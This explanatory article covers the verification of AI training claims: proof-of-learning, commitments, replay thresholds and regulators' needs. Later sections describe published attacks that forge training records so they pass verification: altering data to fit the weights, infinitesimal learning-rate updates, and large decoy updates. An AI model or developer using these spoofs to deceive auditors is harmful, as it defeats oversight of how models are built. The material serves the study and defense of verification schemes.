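# Verifying how an AI model was trained: training records, cryptographic proofs and hardware evidence

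## What it means to verify how a model was trained

Verifying AI training means that someone other than the developer checks the developer's claims about how it made a model. A company may state that its model has a certain architecture, was trained on certain data, or took a certain amount of computation to train. Outsiders mostly have to take these claims on trust. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) points out that rules that identify powerful models by the computation used to train them still rely on developers' own reports. A United Nations brief on frontier AI (2025) uses "verification" broadly to mean one party's ability to attest to another's actions, and applies it to safety tests and computing resources as well as to training. Technical work on verifying the training run itself mostly goes back to 2021, when researchers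 in Toronto and Wisconsin proposed a scheme called proof-of-learning.

### A training run as a chain of updates

A neural network is a large function made of layers of simple arithmetic. Its architecture is the layout: how many layers there are, how wide they are, which functions sit between them. Its weights are the numbers that fill the layout, billions of them in a large language model. Training usually starts from random weights and changes them in small steps. At each step the training program takes a batch (a small set of examples), runs the model on it, and computes a loss, which is a number for how far the outputs are from the wanted ones. It then works out the gradient, the direction in which the weights would have to move to raise the loss fastest, and moves them the opposite way. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, write the step as

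W_i = W_(i−1) − η · ∇L_(i−1)

Here W_(i−1) and W_i are the weights before and after step i. ∇L_(i−1) is the gradient of the average loss over the batch, and η is the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move. If one pass over the dataset takes S steps and the run makes E passes, the run has T = E · S steps and ends with weights W_T.

A model with a single weight w, which predicts w · x, shows how this works. Suppose w is 1 and the batch holds one example, with x = 2 and a correct answer of 4. The model predicts 2, the squared error is 4, and the gradient is 2 · (2 − 4) · 2 = −8. With a learning rate of 0.05, the new weight is 1 + 0.4 = 1.4. The next step starts from this new weight. Anyone who has the old weight, the example and the learning rate can repeat the calculation to check the new weight, without knowing the earlier or later steps.

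Real training runs use an optimizer, a rule for turning gradients into weight changes. Most optimizers also store information between steps, such as running averages of past gradients, called the optimizer state. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) therefore treats a step as a function that takes the weights, the optimizer state and the batch, and returns new weights and a new optimizer state. Resuming such a run exactly requires a saved copy of the optimizer state as well as the weights.

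A claim about how a model was trained can concern its architecture, its data and their order, its objective, its hyperparameters or the computation used. The objective is whatever the loss rewards, such as predicting the next word. Hyperparameters are settings such as the learning rate, batch size and random seed. Computation is the number of operations the run took and the machines that did them. A developer could be truthful about the computation and lie about the data. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) proposes that developers sign a list of such details when they release a model, with dataset versions, code, software libraries, hyperparameters, chip types and start and end times. The signature ties the list to one exact file and to whoever signed it, but doesn't ensure that the list is true.

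### Provers, verifiers and commitments

The prover trained the model and makes a claim about how it was trained, and the verifier checks that claim. For Jia and colleagues, the verifier might be an authority settling who owns a model. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) treats governments as the verifiers and assumes that the prover is willing to break the rules if it can still appear to comply.

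Such a prover must not get the chance to adjust its story once it knows which parts the verifier will look at. A commitment prevents that. It normally relies on a cryptographic hash, a function that turns a file of any size into a short string in such a way that nobody can feasibly find two files with the same string. A prover that publishes the hash of a file today and hands over the file next year cannot swap the file in between. (If the contents are easy to guess, as a learning rate would be, the prover adds a random number before hashing, so that nobody can test guesses against the string.)

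A training run produces many files, and a Merkle root commits to all of them with one hash. Suppose the prover has four checkpoints, or copies of the model saved at different moments, called A, B, C and D. It hashes each one to get a, b, c and d. It then hashes a and b together to get ab, c and d together to get cd, and ab and cd together to get the root, and publishes only the root. To show later that C was among the four, the prover hands over C, d and ab. The verifier hashes C to get c, uses c and d to compute cd, uses ab and cd to compute the root, and checks that it matches the published one. Altering one number in C would change c, cd and the root. The verifier never sees A, B or D. To show that a checkpoint was among a million, the prover would need to supply only about twenty hashes along with it.

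*SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) uses Merkle roots in this way for scientists who check one another's models. The prover publishes a root for each pass over the data. A random draw, based on a number that did not exist before the root was published, then selects which stretches of training the verifier will examine. The order matters because a commitment establishes only when the prover fixed its files, and a prover can also hash an invented checkpoint.

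### Soundness and the rejection of honest provers

Soundness means that a verifier accepts a false claim with only a small, stated probability. Its counterpart in cryptography, completeness, means that an honest prover passes with high probability. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) includes both in its definition of the problem. It requires soundness against every computationally feasible cheat, which is a far stronger requirement than resisting the cheats people have thought to try.

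Reducing one of the two errors tends to increase the other, because honest repetitions of the same training differ slightly. *OVIG* (2026), a scheme for checking training done by an outside provider, counts any run that follows the declared procedure as honest, even if its numerical results differ. The verifier therefore has to allow some tolerance, which a cheat can exploit. In tests on small models, with 100,000 to 500,000 weights, Nguyen and colleagues rejected 0 to 4.4% of honest runs. An error rate of 4.4% would be a nuisance for a scientist who can submit again, but serious for a company facing a penalty.

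Checking only a sample adds a further chance of error, which is easy to calculate. If a share s of the recorded segments is fabricated and the verifier re-runs k segments at random, Nguyen and colleagues show that it catches at least one with probability of at least 1 − (1 − s)^k, provided the prover cannot predict which segments will be chosen. With a tenth of the record fabricated, 44 checks give a 99% chance of detection. With a hundredth fabricated, the same confidence takes 459 checks. If the prover fabricated only one segment in ten thousand, those 459 checks would find it less than 5% of the time. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that a verifier that does much less work than the original training will almost certainly miss a false record that differs in only a few data points. This limit matters when a handful of examples can do harm, but much less when the verifier is checking how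 much computation a run used.

### Four different claims

Papers in this field use similar words for claims that differ a good deal in strength.

The weakest claim is that someone put in the effort of training. Jia and colleagues designed proof-of-learning to show this, by analogy with the proof-of-work puzzles that secure Bitcoin. Their security condition is that producing a false record should take at least as much computation as honest training. A forger who uses that much computation or more does not break the scheme as they define it.

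A stronger claim is that these particular weights came from this particular recorded run. Shavit explains that this is harder to establish because the prover did train the model, so it can alter the true record instead of inventing one, and it may be willing to pay twice the cost of the run to hide a violation. Choi and colleagues set two conditions. The recorded checkpoints must result from the declared data, and the prover must be unable to find a different dataset that would produce the same weights through honest training. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a 2025 report, makes a similar distinction. It says that partial re-running should confirm practically every property of a run, including architecture and hyperparameters, but lists proving that the record is the only feasible one as a separate task.

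Another claim to verify is that nothing else shaped the weights, which Liu and Sharma describe as a run with no undeclared updates. Undeclared training can happen before the record begins, in the gaps between checked segments, or after the last recorded checkpoint. In the simplest case, the prover declares that the finished weights were the random starting point. Another model can also influence the weights by writing the training text, even if the record includes every update. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computation for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went on the final training runs of released models. The rest included generating synthetic data, and a flawless record of a final run would not by itself document how that data was produced. Shavit also notes that publishing records of some models does not prove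 that a company has not trained others in secret.

The last claim is that the finished model has a stated property. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) distinguishes proofs of this kind from proofs that every update ran on the committed data. Its example is *zkLLMPoT* (2026), which uses a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of showing that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The public statement consists of the declared architecture, the objective, some evaluation texts, a commitment to the released weights and a claimed score. A valid proof shows that the weights reach the score on inputs an auditor chose. The computation required does not depend on the number of training steps, which is a great practical advantage. However, the proof does not show how the weights were produced, and stolen weights would score just as well.

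The claim that matters depends on who is asking. Proof of effort is often enough for an owner in a dispute, because a thief has the weights but lacks the training record and does not want to pay to train the model again. The customer of a training service needs more than that, because the provider might skip some of the customer's data or use settings other than those agreed, as Xia and colleagues mention. The customer has to know that the weights it received came from the run it ordered and, if it fears a hidden backdoor, that the provider added nothing.

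A regulator may need any of the stronger claims, depending on the rule. Shavit's examples include limits on total computation, kinds of training data, the share of steps that use reinforcement learning (training by reward), and benchmark scores. A limit on benchmark scores concerns only the finished model. A limit on computation is of little use unless the regulator can rule out undeclared training, because a prover could submit a truthful record of only half the run. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) lists the verification of training data, computing workloads and model properties as separate open problems, and proof-of-learning as another. There is little reason to expect one method to solve them all.

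### Why the finished weights are not enough

A verifier who has a model's weights and the code that runs them can read most of its architecture directly, but cannot directly read the training data, the objective or the order of events during training.

The one-weight model shows why. Its weight went from 1 to 1.4 after an example with x = 2 and an answer of 4. An example with x = 1 and an answer of 5 gives a gradient of 2 · (1 − 5) · 1 = −8, and so the same new weight. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) argues that real networks can also end up with identical weights after training on two datasets with no example in common. Researchers dispute how easily anyone could arrange this in practice. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) proves that in a fully connected network, two different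 batches of one example each never give the same gradient. The proof does not cover the much larger batches that developers normally use.

A model's weights carry some traces of its training. In *Training Leaves Traces*, Thakur and Khoury (2026) compared the weights of pairs of models and correctly sorted ten public models into three that descend from Meta's LLaMA-2 and seven that do not. Their score is symmetric, so it cannot distinguish parent from child, and it gives no information about training data or settings. *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (2025) uses the weights from before and after training to select texts likely to have been in the training data. The selected texts were good enough to train another model well even when none of them had been in the true training set. The method is therefore useful for training a similar model, but its selection could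 be entirely wrong as evidence of what a developer used.

### Why the verifier cannot just repeat the run

A verifier can check a small model by repeating the whole training run. In *SciCheck*, for example, the verifier trains a complete reference model. Frontier models take too much computation for this to be routine. Choi and colleagues note that a government that routinely repeated training runs would need as much computation for audits as all AI developers combined, and Epoch AI estimates that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Developers would also be reluctant to hand over their data and weights.

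Even a verifier with enough money to repeat the whole training run would have trouble interpreting the result. Two runs that start from different random weights produce different final weights, both equally valid. Fixing the starting weights and the order of the data helps, but small hardware-level differences in arithmetic still build up until the runs diverge, so a mismatch at the end does not prove that the prover lied. However, Nguyen and colleagues note that repeating a few steps from a known state, with known batches, gives the same result up to rounding error. A prover that saves checkpoints during training therefore gives the verifier many short segments to choose from, each of which takes little compute to repeat and gives a result close enough to the original to compare.

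## Proof-of-learning: checkpoints that a verifier can re-run (2021)

Jia and colleagues built proof-of-learning on such short segments of training. The prover trains as it normally would, but also logs its checkpoints and the data it used between them.

### Ownership disputes and outsourced training

One intended use of proof-of-learning is to settle disputes over who owns a model. Only the company that trained the model has the thousands of intermediate states behind the final weights, and these are evidence that it did the computation. In *Arbitrating the integrity of stochastic gradient descent with proof-of-learning*, Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) compare this to owning a car that one has paid for.

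The other use is training that a model's owner hands out to machines it does not control. A worker machine may be faulty, or its operator may return made-up updates to save effort or disrupt the run. Here the worker is the prover and the model's owner is the verifier. *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (2025) takes a related approach in which the client does not have to repeat anything itself. The client splits the run into parts, gives randomly chosen parts to several cloud providers at once, and compares the updates that come back. (This presumably fails if the providers collude.)

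In the 2021 threat model, the attacker has the final weights, the architecture, the loss, the optimizer and the hyperparameters, and can read and alter the training data. The attacker lacks the randomness of the original run, namely the starting weights, the order of the batches, the random seeds and the small irregularities of the hardware. These assumptions fit a thief but not a company that falsifies the record of its own run, because the company has all the randomness too. A regulator would mostly have to worry about the company.

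Jia and colleagues state what they want from the scheme as two conditions on expected cost, which combine into

E[C_V] ≤ E[C_T] ≤ E[C_A]

where C_V is the cost of verifying, C_T the cost of honest training and C_A the cost of faking a record. Checking should cost no more than training, and faking no less.

### The training record

The record has four parts:

- the weights at every k-th training step, where k is the checkpointing interval
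- the indices of the examples in each batch, in order
- a signature of those examples, in practice a hash
- auxiliary information, such as the architecture, loss, optimizer and hyperparameters.

The prover encrypts the record so that only the verifier can read it, signs it, and publishes it or its signature with a timestamp. This prevents a thief from copying the record and claiming to have had it first. If the training data are private, the prover publishes only their hashes and hands over the examples if there is a dispute.

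The code that Jia and colleagues released differs a little from this description. It saves the optimizer state along with the weights, which a replay needs. But it hashes the whole dataset once instead of hashing each batch, and the hash covers the images but not their labels. A prover could relabel every image afterwards and the hash would still match. That hardly matters in a research prototype, but in a regulator's version the hash would have to cover everything that affects an update.

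### Replaying a segment

The verifier works through the record as follows:

1. It checks the signature, decrypts the record, and checks that the starting weights are acceptable.
2. It measures the distance between each checkpoint and the next. Within each epoch (one pass over the data) it picks the Q pairs that lie furthest apart.
3. For each of these pairs it obtains the data for the steps in between and checks them against the recorded hashes.
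4. It loads the earlier checkpoint, W_t, and runs k training steps with the recorded batches and settings. The result is W′_(t+k).
5. It rejects the whole record if the distance between W′_(t+k) and the recorded W_(t+k) exceeds a threshold δ. If every chosen pair passes, it accepts.

The distance can be the Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between corresponding weights. Every replay starts from recorded weights, so errors from one replay do not carry over into the next.

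For example, a model might have a single weight w and the loss ½(w − 3)². The gradient is w − 3, so training pulls w towards 3. If w starts at 0 and the learning rate is 0.1, the first step gives 0 − 0.1 · (−3) = 0.3. The second gives 0.3 − 0.1 · (−2.7) = 0.57, and the next two give 0.813 and 1.0317. If k is 2, the prover logs the weights 0, 0.57 and 1.0317, but not 0.3 or 0.813, together with the loss and the learning rate.

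To check the second segment, the verifier loads 0.57 and takes two steps. Suppose its chip rounds a little differently and it gets 1.0318. With a tolerance of 0.001, it accepts the record. If the prover had recorded 1.5, the verifier would find a gap of almost 0.47 and reject it. But the verifier would also accept 1.0322, even though no honest run produced that number.

A prover can use this allowance again in every segment. If it adds 0.001 at each checkpoint and trains on from there, each segment passes and the weight settles near 3.005 instead of 3. The error stays small here because training keeps moving the weight back toward 3, which is not guaranteed in a large network. A looser tolerance, such as 0.5, is much worse. An honest run would move the weight by only 0.46 in the second segment, so the verifier would accept a record in which it stayed at 0.57 throughout.

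### Setting the threshold

The threshold has to lie above the reproduction error of an honest run, or honest provers fail. It also has to lie well below the distance between two models that different people trained separately, or unrelated weights would pass as a match. Jia and colleagues measure this second quantity, the reference distance, by training pairs of models with the same architecture and data but different starting weights and batch orders. (The one-weight model has no useful reference distance, because all its runs end near 3. Large networks have a great many possible end points.)

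Jia and colleagues tested two residual networks, a common type of image classifier. They trained the small ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, a set of pictures in ten classes, and the deeper ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. Each dataset has 50,000 training images of 32 by 32 pixels. Each run had 200 epochs of 390 steps, or 78,000 steps. The table gives the reproduction errors they found, in Euclidean distance and as a share of the reference distance.

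| What the verifier repeats | ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| One step | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| The whole run | 0.955 | 0.815 |
| The whole run, with deterministic operations | 0.569 | 0.816 |

Even with the same starting weights and the same batches in the same order, repeating the whole run gives a model nearly as far from the original as an unrelated one. Deterministic operations are settings in the training software that remove some sources of randomness. They reduced the reproduction error for the smaller network but not for the larger one. They also slowed training and lowered accuracy by more than a percentage point. The learning rate had little effect on the error until the rate reached 1, where training probably became unstable.

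In practice, Jia and colleagues set the threshold at about a hundredth of the reference distance, which is roughly ten times the honest single-step error for ResNet-20 and five times for ResNet-50. The reference distance for ResNet-20 was 71.4, so the threshold would be about 0.7 and the honest error about 0.07. The 2021 paper also gives a looser rule of thumb, which sets the threshold at the average size of a few gradient updates. With a checkpoint at every step, that rule would let a prover record no movement wherever the true update was smaller than the threshold.

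There is no theory for choosing where in the gap to set the threshold. In *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022) point out that researchers lack a precise model of how hardware noise affects training, so they cannot tune the threshold to be provably best at telling honest from dishonest segments. Several of the paper's authors had worked on the original scheme.

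More recent schemes set the threshold differently. Nguyen and colleagues, for example, divide the error by the distance the weights moved during the segment, so a segment with no movement gets an error of 1. The verifier then replays segments of its own training run and, by default, sets the threshold at ten times the largest error it sees. For a small convolutional network (the usual kind for images), this produced thresholds from 0.05 to 0.84. One partly invented segment, in which the prover had computed 35 of the 50 steps and skipped the rest, passed with an error of 0.58 against a threshold of 0.65.

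*OVIG* compares gradients instead of distances between weights, partly because common operations such as clipping, which caps the size of a gradient, can shrink a deviation before it reaches the weights. A single distance can also hide a large change to a few weights among millions of small differences that arise in honest training, so the scheme compares the whole spread of differences.

### Checking where the run began

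A thief could train a stolen model for a few more steps, record those steps honestly, and claim that the stolen weights were a random starting point. To prevent this, the prover must state which distribution it drew its starting weights from, choosing from a public list of standard ones. The verifier then uses a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to measure how plausibly each layer's starting weights came from that distribution.

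In experiments by Jia and colleagues, the test detected even brief training. At least one layer of ResNet-20 failed it after an average of seven training steps, and one layer of ResNet-50 failed after a single step. At that point the models were barely more accurate than random guessing, at 10.5% on ten classes and 1.1% on a hundred. Ordinary trained weights are therefore hard to pass off as freshly initialized ones. However, the test checks only the values in a layer, not their arrangement, so it cannot rule out starting weights that someone arranged on purpose.

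Many developers start from an existing model instead of random weights. The prover must then supply an earlier proof for the starting model, which may depend on a still earlier proof. The chances of passing multiply along such a chain, so an honest prover with a 99% chance of passing each check has about a 90% chance of passing a chain of ten. Jia and colleagues had no real chains to test and left the problem open.

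### Why the verifier checks the largest updates

With this test in place, a thief needs a record that begins with random weights and ends with the stolen model. The thief could briefly train a new model, replace its weights with the stolen ones, and train honestly for one more epoch. Every segment of this record is genuine except the one containing the replacement.

Jia and colleagues built such records for both networks. The jump was about as long as the reference distance and much longer than any honest update, so the verifier could find it by checking only the largest update in each epoch. This requires replaying 200 single steps. Checking 200 steps at random would have had only a 1 in 390 chance of finding the jump. They also argue that false records will tend to contain large updates, because honest training takes small steps to avoid overshooting, and a cheat who wants to save computation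 has to cover the same distance in fewer steps.

A dishonest prover can exploit this method by working out which segments the verifier will check. If it knows Q, it could train with a very high learning rate for Q steps in each epoch. These updates would be genuine and also the largest, so the verifier would check only those. Jia and colleagues mention this problem and suggest using a larger Q, adding some random checks, or checking the model's accuracy along the way, since huge updates would probably lower it.

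Nguyen and colleagues draw segments at random after the prover has committed to the record. The prover can't predict which segments will be checked, but a few fake ones can again escape selection. With ten segments replayed per run, 31% to 49% of the records in which a tenth was invented passed the check. A single altered segment would have had a 1.5% to 12% chance of selection. A verifier could reasonably replay both random segments and those with the largest updates, since comparing the lengths of all updates requires no replay.

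The per-epoch rule also suits the image classifiers of 2021 better than large language models, which typically see most of their training text once or a few times. Training on CIFAR for 200 epochs gave the verifier 200 groups of segments to pick from. For a run with one epoch, the verifier would have to divide the record in some other way.

### Storage and verification costs

With E epochs of S steps, the record contains E · S / k checkpoints, and the verifier repeats a share Q · k / S of the run. A larger k therefore saves storage and costs computation. Fang and colleagues put the size of ResNet-20 at about 270,000 weights, or roughly 1.1 megabytes at four bytes each. For the CIFAR-10 run with Q = 1, this gives:

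| Steps between checkpoints (k) | Checkpoints | Storage for weights | Share of the run repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78,000 | 84 GB | 0.26% |
| 39 | 2,000 | 2.2 GB | 10% |
| 390 | 200 | 0.2 GB | 100% |

Saving the optimizer state takes additional storage, while rounding the saved weights to two bytes halves their size with little added error. Many developers already save one checkpoint per epoch, so the record need not take any extra storage, and Jia and colleagues stress that this interval keeps the reproduction error well below that of a whole run. But each epoch then has only one segment, so a verifier who checks the largest segment of every epoch repeats all of the training. The threshold must also rise to allow for the larger error of a 390-step replay. Saving checkpoints more often allows a tighter threshold and verification with less computation, but makes the record larger.

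The prover can store less if the verifier draws segments during training. In the scheme of Nguyen and colleagues, the prover commits to each epoch, keeps only the segments the verifier then draws, and deletes the others, which cut storage by a factor of 5 to 17. But if the prover knows before training ends that the last draw has happened, it can fake the rest of the run without being caught, so the verifier's selection rule must reveal nothing about later epochs.

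Replaying training steps also exposes data to the verifier, which is a problem when the data are private. Jia and colleagues give the expected share of the dataset that the verifier sees as 1 − (1 − Q · k / S)^E. For the CIFAR-10 run with Q = 1 and k = 1, this is about 40%, although the verifier repeats only 0.26% of the steps. The share is so much larger because the checked steps come from 200 different epochs, and the images are reshuffled for each epoch, so these steps rarely use the same images. A cryptographic protocol could in principle let the two parties do the replay without revealing the data, but it would require considerably more computation.

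### Why a false record was expected to be expensive

Jia and colleagues consider four kinds of spoof. A cheat could try to reproduce the owner's record exactly, or to find a different valid record that ends in the same weights. It could also submit a record with invalid steps and hope that the verifier misses them, as with the jump. Or it could change the stolen model slightly and produce a valid record for the changed version.

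The argument against exact reproduction is about randomness. The authors write a training step as the usual update plus a noise term z_t, which stands for the irregularities of hardware and software:

W_(t+1) = W_t − η · ∇L_t + z_t

If the noise could take just two values at each step, there would be 2 possible paths after one step, 1,024 after ten, and 2^78,000 after 78,000. Entropy measures this spread on a logarithmic scale, so it grows in proportion to the number of steps. Jia and colleagues prove this assuming that the noise at each step is independent and follows the same distribution. Even a thief who knew every setting and the batch order would almost certainly end up on a different path.

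The proof covers only exact reproduction, but a thief can use any other record within the tolerance. The noise makes the owner's record hard to guess, but it is also the reason the verifier needs a tolerance. If engineers removed the noise, as later schemes for exact replay do, the only secrets left would be things like the random seed and the order of the data.

For the second kind of spoof, a thief might start from the stolen weights and run gradient descent backwards. At each step it would have to solve

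W_(t−1) − W_t − η · ∇L(W_(t−1)) = 0

for the unknown earlier weights W_(t−1). In the one-weight example this is easy: w_(t−1) = (w_t − 0.3) / 0.9, which takes 0.57 back to 0.3. For a deep network there is no known formula, because the gradient depends on the weights that the thief is trying to find. It has to guess, compute the gradient at the guess, and improve the guess. Each attempt costs about as much as a training step, so undoing a step costs at least as much as doing it.

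Jia and colleagues support this with a second theorem, that the backward process has at least as much entropy as the forward one. They suspect, but do not prove, that it has strictly more in real networks. They also conjecture that going backwards with numerical solvers always takes at least as much computation as training. In tests on LeNet-5, a small network for handwritten digits, going backwards took at least ten times as many gradient computations as training. Taking bigger backward steps to shorten the record made the errors grow quickly.

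They also ran both residual networks backwards for 50 steps and checked the resulting records. In Euclidean distance, the errors were 0.048 of the reference distance for ResNet-20 and 0.016 for ResNet-50, against 0.001 and 0.002 for honest steps. A threshold of 0.01 rejects both, though ResNet-50 only narrowly. If the verifier adds up the absolute differences instead, the ResNet-50 figure falls to 0.005, which would pass. After 50 steps backwards from a model trained for 50 steps, the weights also failed the test for random initialization by a wide margin, so the record had no believable starting point.

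A thief can also train forwards from a random start and add a term to the loss that pulls the weights towards the stolen ones. The verifier would notice this term because it appears in the declared loss and contains the final weights before the run has reached them. Ordinary gradient methods can't hide the pull in the training data, because the term doesn't depend on the data and so gives no gradient for changing the data. Methods without gradients took far more computation than training. In the fourth kind of spoof, the thief slightly changes the stolen model, but still has to explain where that model came from, which requires the same jump or the same pull.

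The argument that records are hard to fake rests on two theorems about entropy, a conjecture about one way of running training backwards, and experiments with the spoofing methods that the authors thought of. The abstract of the 2021 paper makes the stronger claim that the analyses and experiments show that faking a record takes at least as much work as gradient descent. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that the original work had no formal security analysis of the verification procedure. Such an analysis would require knowing whether having the final weights makes it easier to find an acceptable training path to them, which is an open problem in learning theory. Other researchers soon found ways to produce records that passed verification with less computation.

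## False training records that passed the check (2021 to 2025)

Published spoofs of proof-of-learning exploit three weak points: the tolerance, the choice of segments to replay, and the test of the starting weights. Researchers tested them on small image classifiers. The forger is usually someone who has stolen the finished weights, but the same methods should also work for a company falsifying its own record.

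### Altering the data to suit the weights

In *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021), Zhang, Liu and colleagues adapted a method for fooling image classifiers. An adversarial example is an image with changes too slight for a person to notice that make a model give a wrong answer. Attackers find the changes by optimizing the image instead of the model. Zhang and colleagues optimized training images in the same way, so that training on them would move the model along a path the forger chose. Jia and colleagues had expected that fitting data to a chosen path would take too much computation.

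The simplest version of the attack failed. The forger briefly trained a new model, then altered one batch so that a single step would jump to the stolen weights. On CIFAR-10 this took about 4,600 seconds, roughly as long as honest training, and the error was still 0.28 of the reference distance, compared with 0.03 for an honest record.

The versions that worked avoid the jump. The forger draws starting weights from the permitted distribution but arranges them to lie close to the stolen ones, which the test for random initialization cannot detect. The forger then invents a series of checkpoints between the two, each close enough to the one before to fall within the verifier's tolerance. The altered images only have to keep the model where it is, which is much easier than moving it to a particular point. On CIFAR-10, a few rounds of adjustment cut the average loss from 0.43 to 0.04 and the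 squared length of the gradient from 61 to 0.12. When the verifier replays a segment, the model hardly moves, and the next checkpoint is close enough to pass. A replay can therefore end near the recorded weights without having followed the prover's path.

Zhang and colleagues count about 31 gradient computations for each step of such a record, so the forger saves time only if the record is much shorter than an honest one. But if it is too short, the gaps between checkpoints become too large to pass the check. The table gives the record lengths, in steps, at which the attack passed and took less time than honest training.

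| Dataset and network | Honest run | Altering one batch at a time | Altering a whole segment together |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | 78,000 | 1,000 to 4,000 | 1,000 to 6,000 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 78,000 | 1,300 to 1,700 | 1,500 to 4,000 |
| Ten ImageNet classes, ResNet-18 | 20,200 | 500 to 3,000 | 500 to 18,000 |

The attack also worked when the forger's images did not overlap with the owner's, and when the forger used the slowest of four graphics processors and the owner used the fastest. Zhang and colleagues could make the accuracy of the invented checkpoints rise roughly as it does in honest training, so checking their accuracy would not have exposed the forgery. They suggest tightening the tolerance in the later stages of training, when honest training produces smaller errors, but admit that a forger could respond by spacing the later checkpoints more closely.

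### The dispute over the checkpointing interval

The first reply was *Are adversarial examples against proof-of-learning adversarial?* by Fang, Jia and colleagues. They noticed that even the honest records in the attack paper had errors about a tenth the size of those in the 2021 experiments. They had obtained such small errors only when they created and checked a record on the same machine, and they suspected that Zhang and colleagues had done this. They also found that the attack failed on CIFAR-100 with a checkpoint every ten steps instead of every hundred. They thought that publishing hashes of the training data instead of the data itself would remove much of the remaining danger.

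In their longer 2022 paper, Fang and colleagues report that they could not get the single-jump attack to work either. Their explanation is that a CIFAR image has 3,072 whole numbers between 0 and 255, whereas an update to ResNet-20 has 270,000 continuous ones. But the forger can alter a whole batch, and 128 images contain about 393,000 numbers, so the repeated failures are better evidence against the attack than this count is.

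Fang and colleagues accept that the gradual attack can succeed, but only if the check is loose enough. Zhang and colleagues used an interval of 100 steps and, on CIFAR-100, a tolerance of a tenth of the reference distance. When Fang and colleagues cut both tenfold, the attack's search for suitable images no longer converged. One reason is that training software adds small constants for numerical stability, which keep the gradient from reaching zero. Fang and colleagues also object that the verifier, not the attacker, should set the interval.

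This objection limits the attack but does not rule it out. Zhang and colleagues chose a checkpoint every 100 steps, which is stricter than the 2021 paper's suggestion of one per epoch, or every 390 steps. Saving one every ten steps would mean 7,800 checkpoints for ResNet-20, or about 8.4 gigabytes of weights, compared with 0.2 gigabytes at one per epoch. Hiding the training data is not enough either, because Fang and colleagues later found attacks that need no real training data.

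### Updates too small to fail

The infinitesimal update attack exploits the use of one fixed tolerance for every step. The forger again invents closely spaced checkpoints between a random start and the stolen weights. This time the forger declares a learning rate so small that no gradient could move the model noticeably, rather than altering images to shrink the gradient.

A forged record can pass the check in the one-weight model with loss ½(w − 3)². With a learning rate of 0.1 and a checkpoint every two steps, the honest record began 0, 0.57, 1.0317, and the verifier allowed an error of 0.001. A thief who has stolen the final weight, 3, could write down 0, 0.0005, 0.001 and so on up to 3, without computing any gradients, and declare a learning rate of one millionth. To check the first segment, the verifier loads 0 and takes two steps. The gradient is about −3, so the weight moves to 0.000006.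 This differs from the recorded 0.0005 by less than half the tolerance, so the segment passes, and so do the other 5,999.

A stricter tolerance doesn't help much. A tolerance of 0.00005 would reject the honest prover whose result differed from the verifier's by 0.0001 because of rounding, while the thief could still pass by adding more checkpoints. The same holds for ResNet-20. If a random start lies about one reference distance, or 71, from the stolen weights and the record has a checkpoint at each of 78,000 steps, each invented movement is about 0.0009. Repeating an honest step gives an error of about 0.07, so any fixed tolerance that accepts the honest step would also accept the invented one.

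Fang and colleagues tested the attack on both residual networks against a verifier that replayed every update. The errors stayed well below a tolerance of 0.008 of the reference distance. They were consistently smaller than those from Zhang and colleagues' attack, and less than a tenth as large on CIFAR-100.

The 2021 protocol accepts the prover's settings without question, even a learning rate of one millionth. A person reading the record might question that rate, but many honest runs also lower the learning rate towards the end. Requiring a minimum learning rate would stop this version of the attack, but a gradient close to zero has the same effect.

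### Large updates as a decoy

The other attack, which Fang and colleagues call blindfold top-Q, exploits verifiers that check only the Q largest updates in each epoch. Jia and colleagues had foreseen this attack. The forger makes Q genuine but oversized updates and invents the rest. With Q set to 5, the verifier picked the five genuine updates every time. The forger has to know Q, so a verifier that replayed more updates than it had announced would find invalid ones.

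Both attacks need far less computation than altering images. Fang and colleagues measure this computation in forward passes. A forward pass is one run of the model on a batch, and a full training step is equivalent to about three. The table applies their formulas to a record with a checkpoint every ten steps, assuming ten rounds of image adjustment and Q = 5.

| How the prover makes a ten-step segment | Forward passes |
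|---|---|
| Honest training | 30 |
| Altering images, one batch at a time | 4,310 |
| Altering images, a whole segment together | 431 |
| Infinitesimal updates | at most 1 |
| Blindfold top-Q | about 5 on average |

The image-altering attack can still be faster than honest training because its records are short, but its running time is uncertain. Fang and colleagues timed the released code and found it several times slower than Zhang and colleagues' formula implies. By their figure, even the shortest successful CIFAR-10 record made one batch at a time would take longer to produce than honest training, which conflicts with the running times that Zhang and colleagues measured. The newer attacks are clearly faster than honest training because they require almost no training.

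If the verifier draws segments at random after the prover has committed to its record, a forger can't control which segments are checked but can still pass by luck. Nguyen and colleagues tested 45 records from a small convolutional network, each with a tenth of its content invented, and 22 passed. In 21 of those 22, none of the ten random draws had landed on an invented segment.

### Three open problems

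Fang and colleagues trace these weaknesses to open questions in learning theory, including how to set the tolerance. They prove that for any checkpoint there is a smallest tolerance that accepts honest updates at a chosen rate, such as 99%. Under an assumption about what false updates look like, there is also a largest tolerance that keeps their acceptance rate below a chosen limit, such as 1%. If the smallest tolerance exceeds the largest, no setting achieves both aims. The proofs do not show how to calculate either value.

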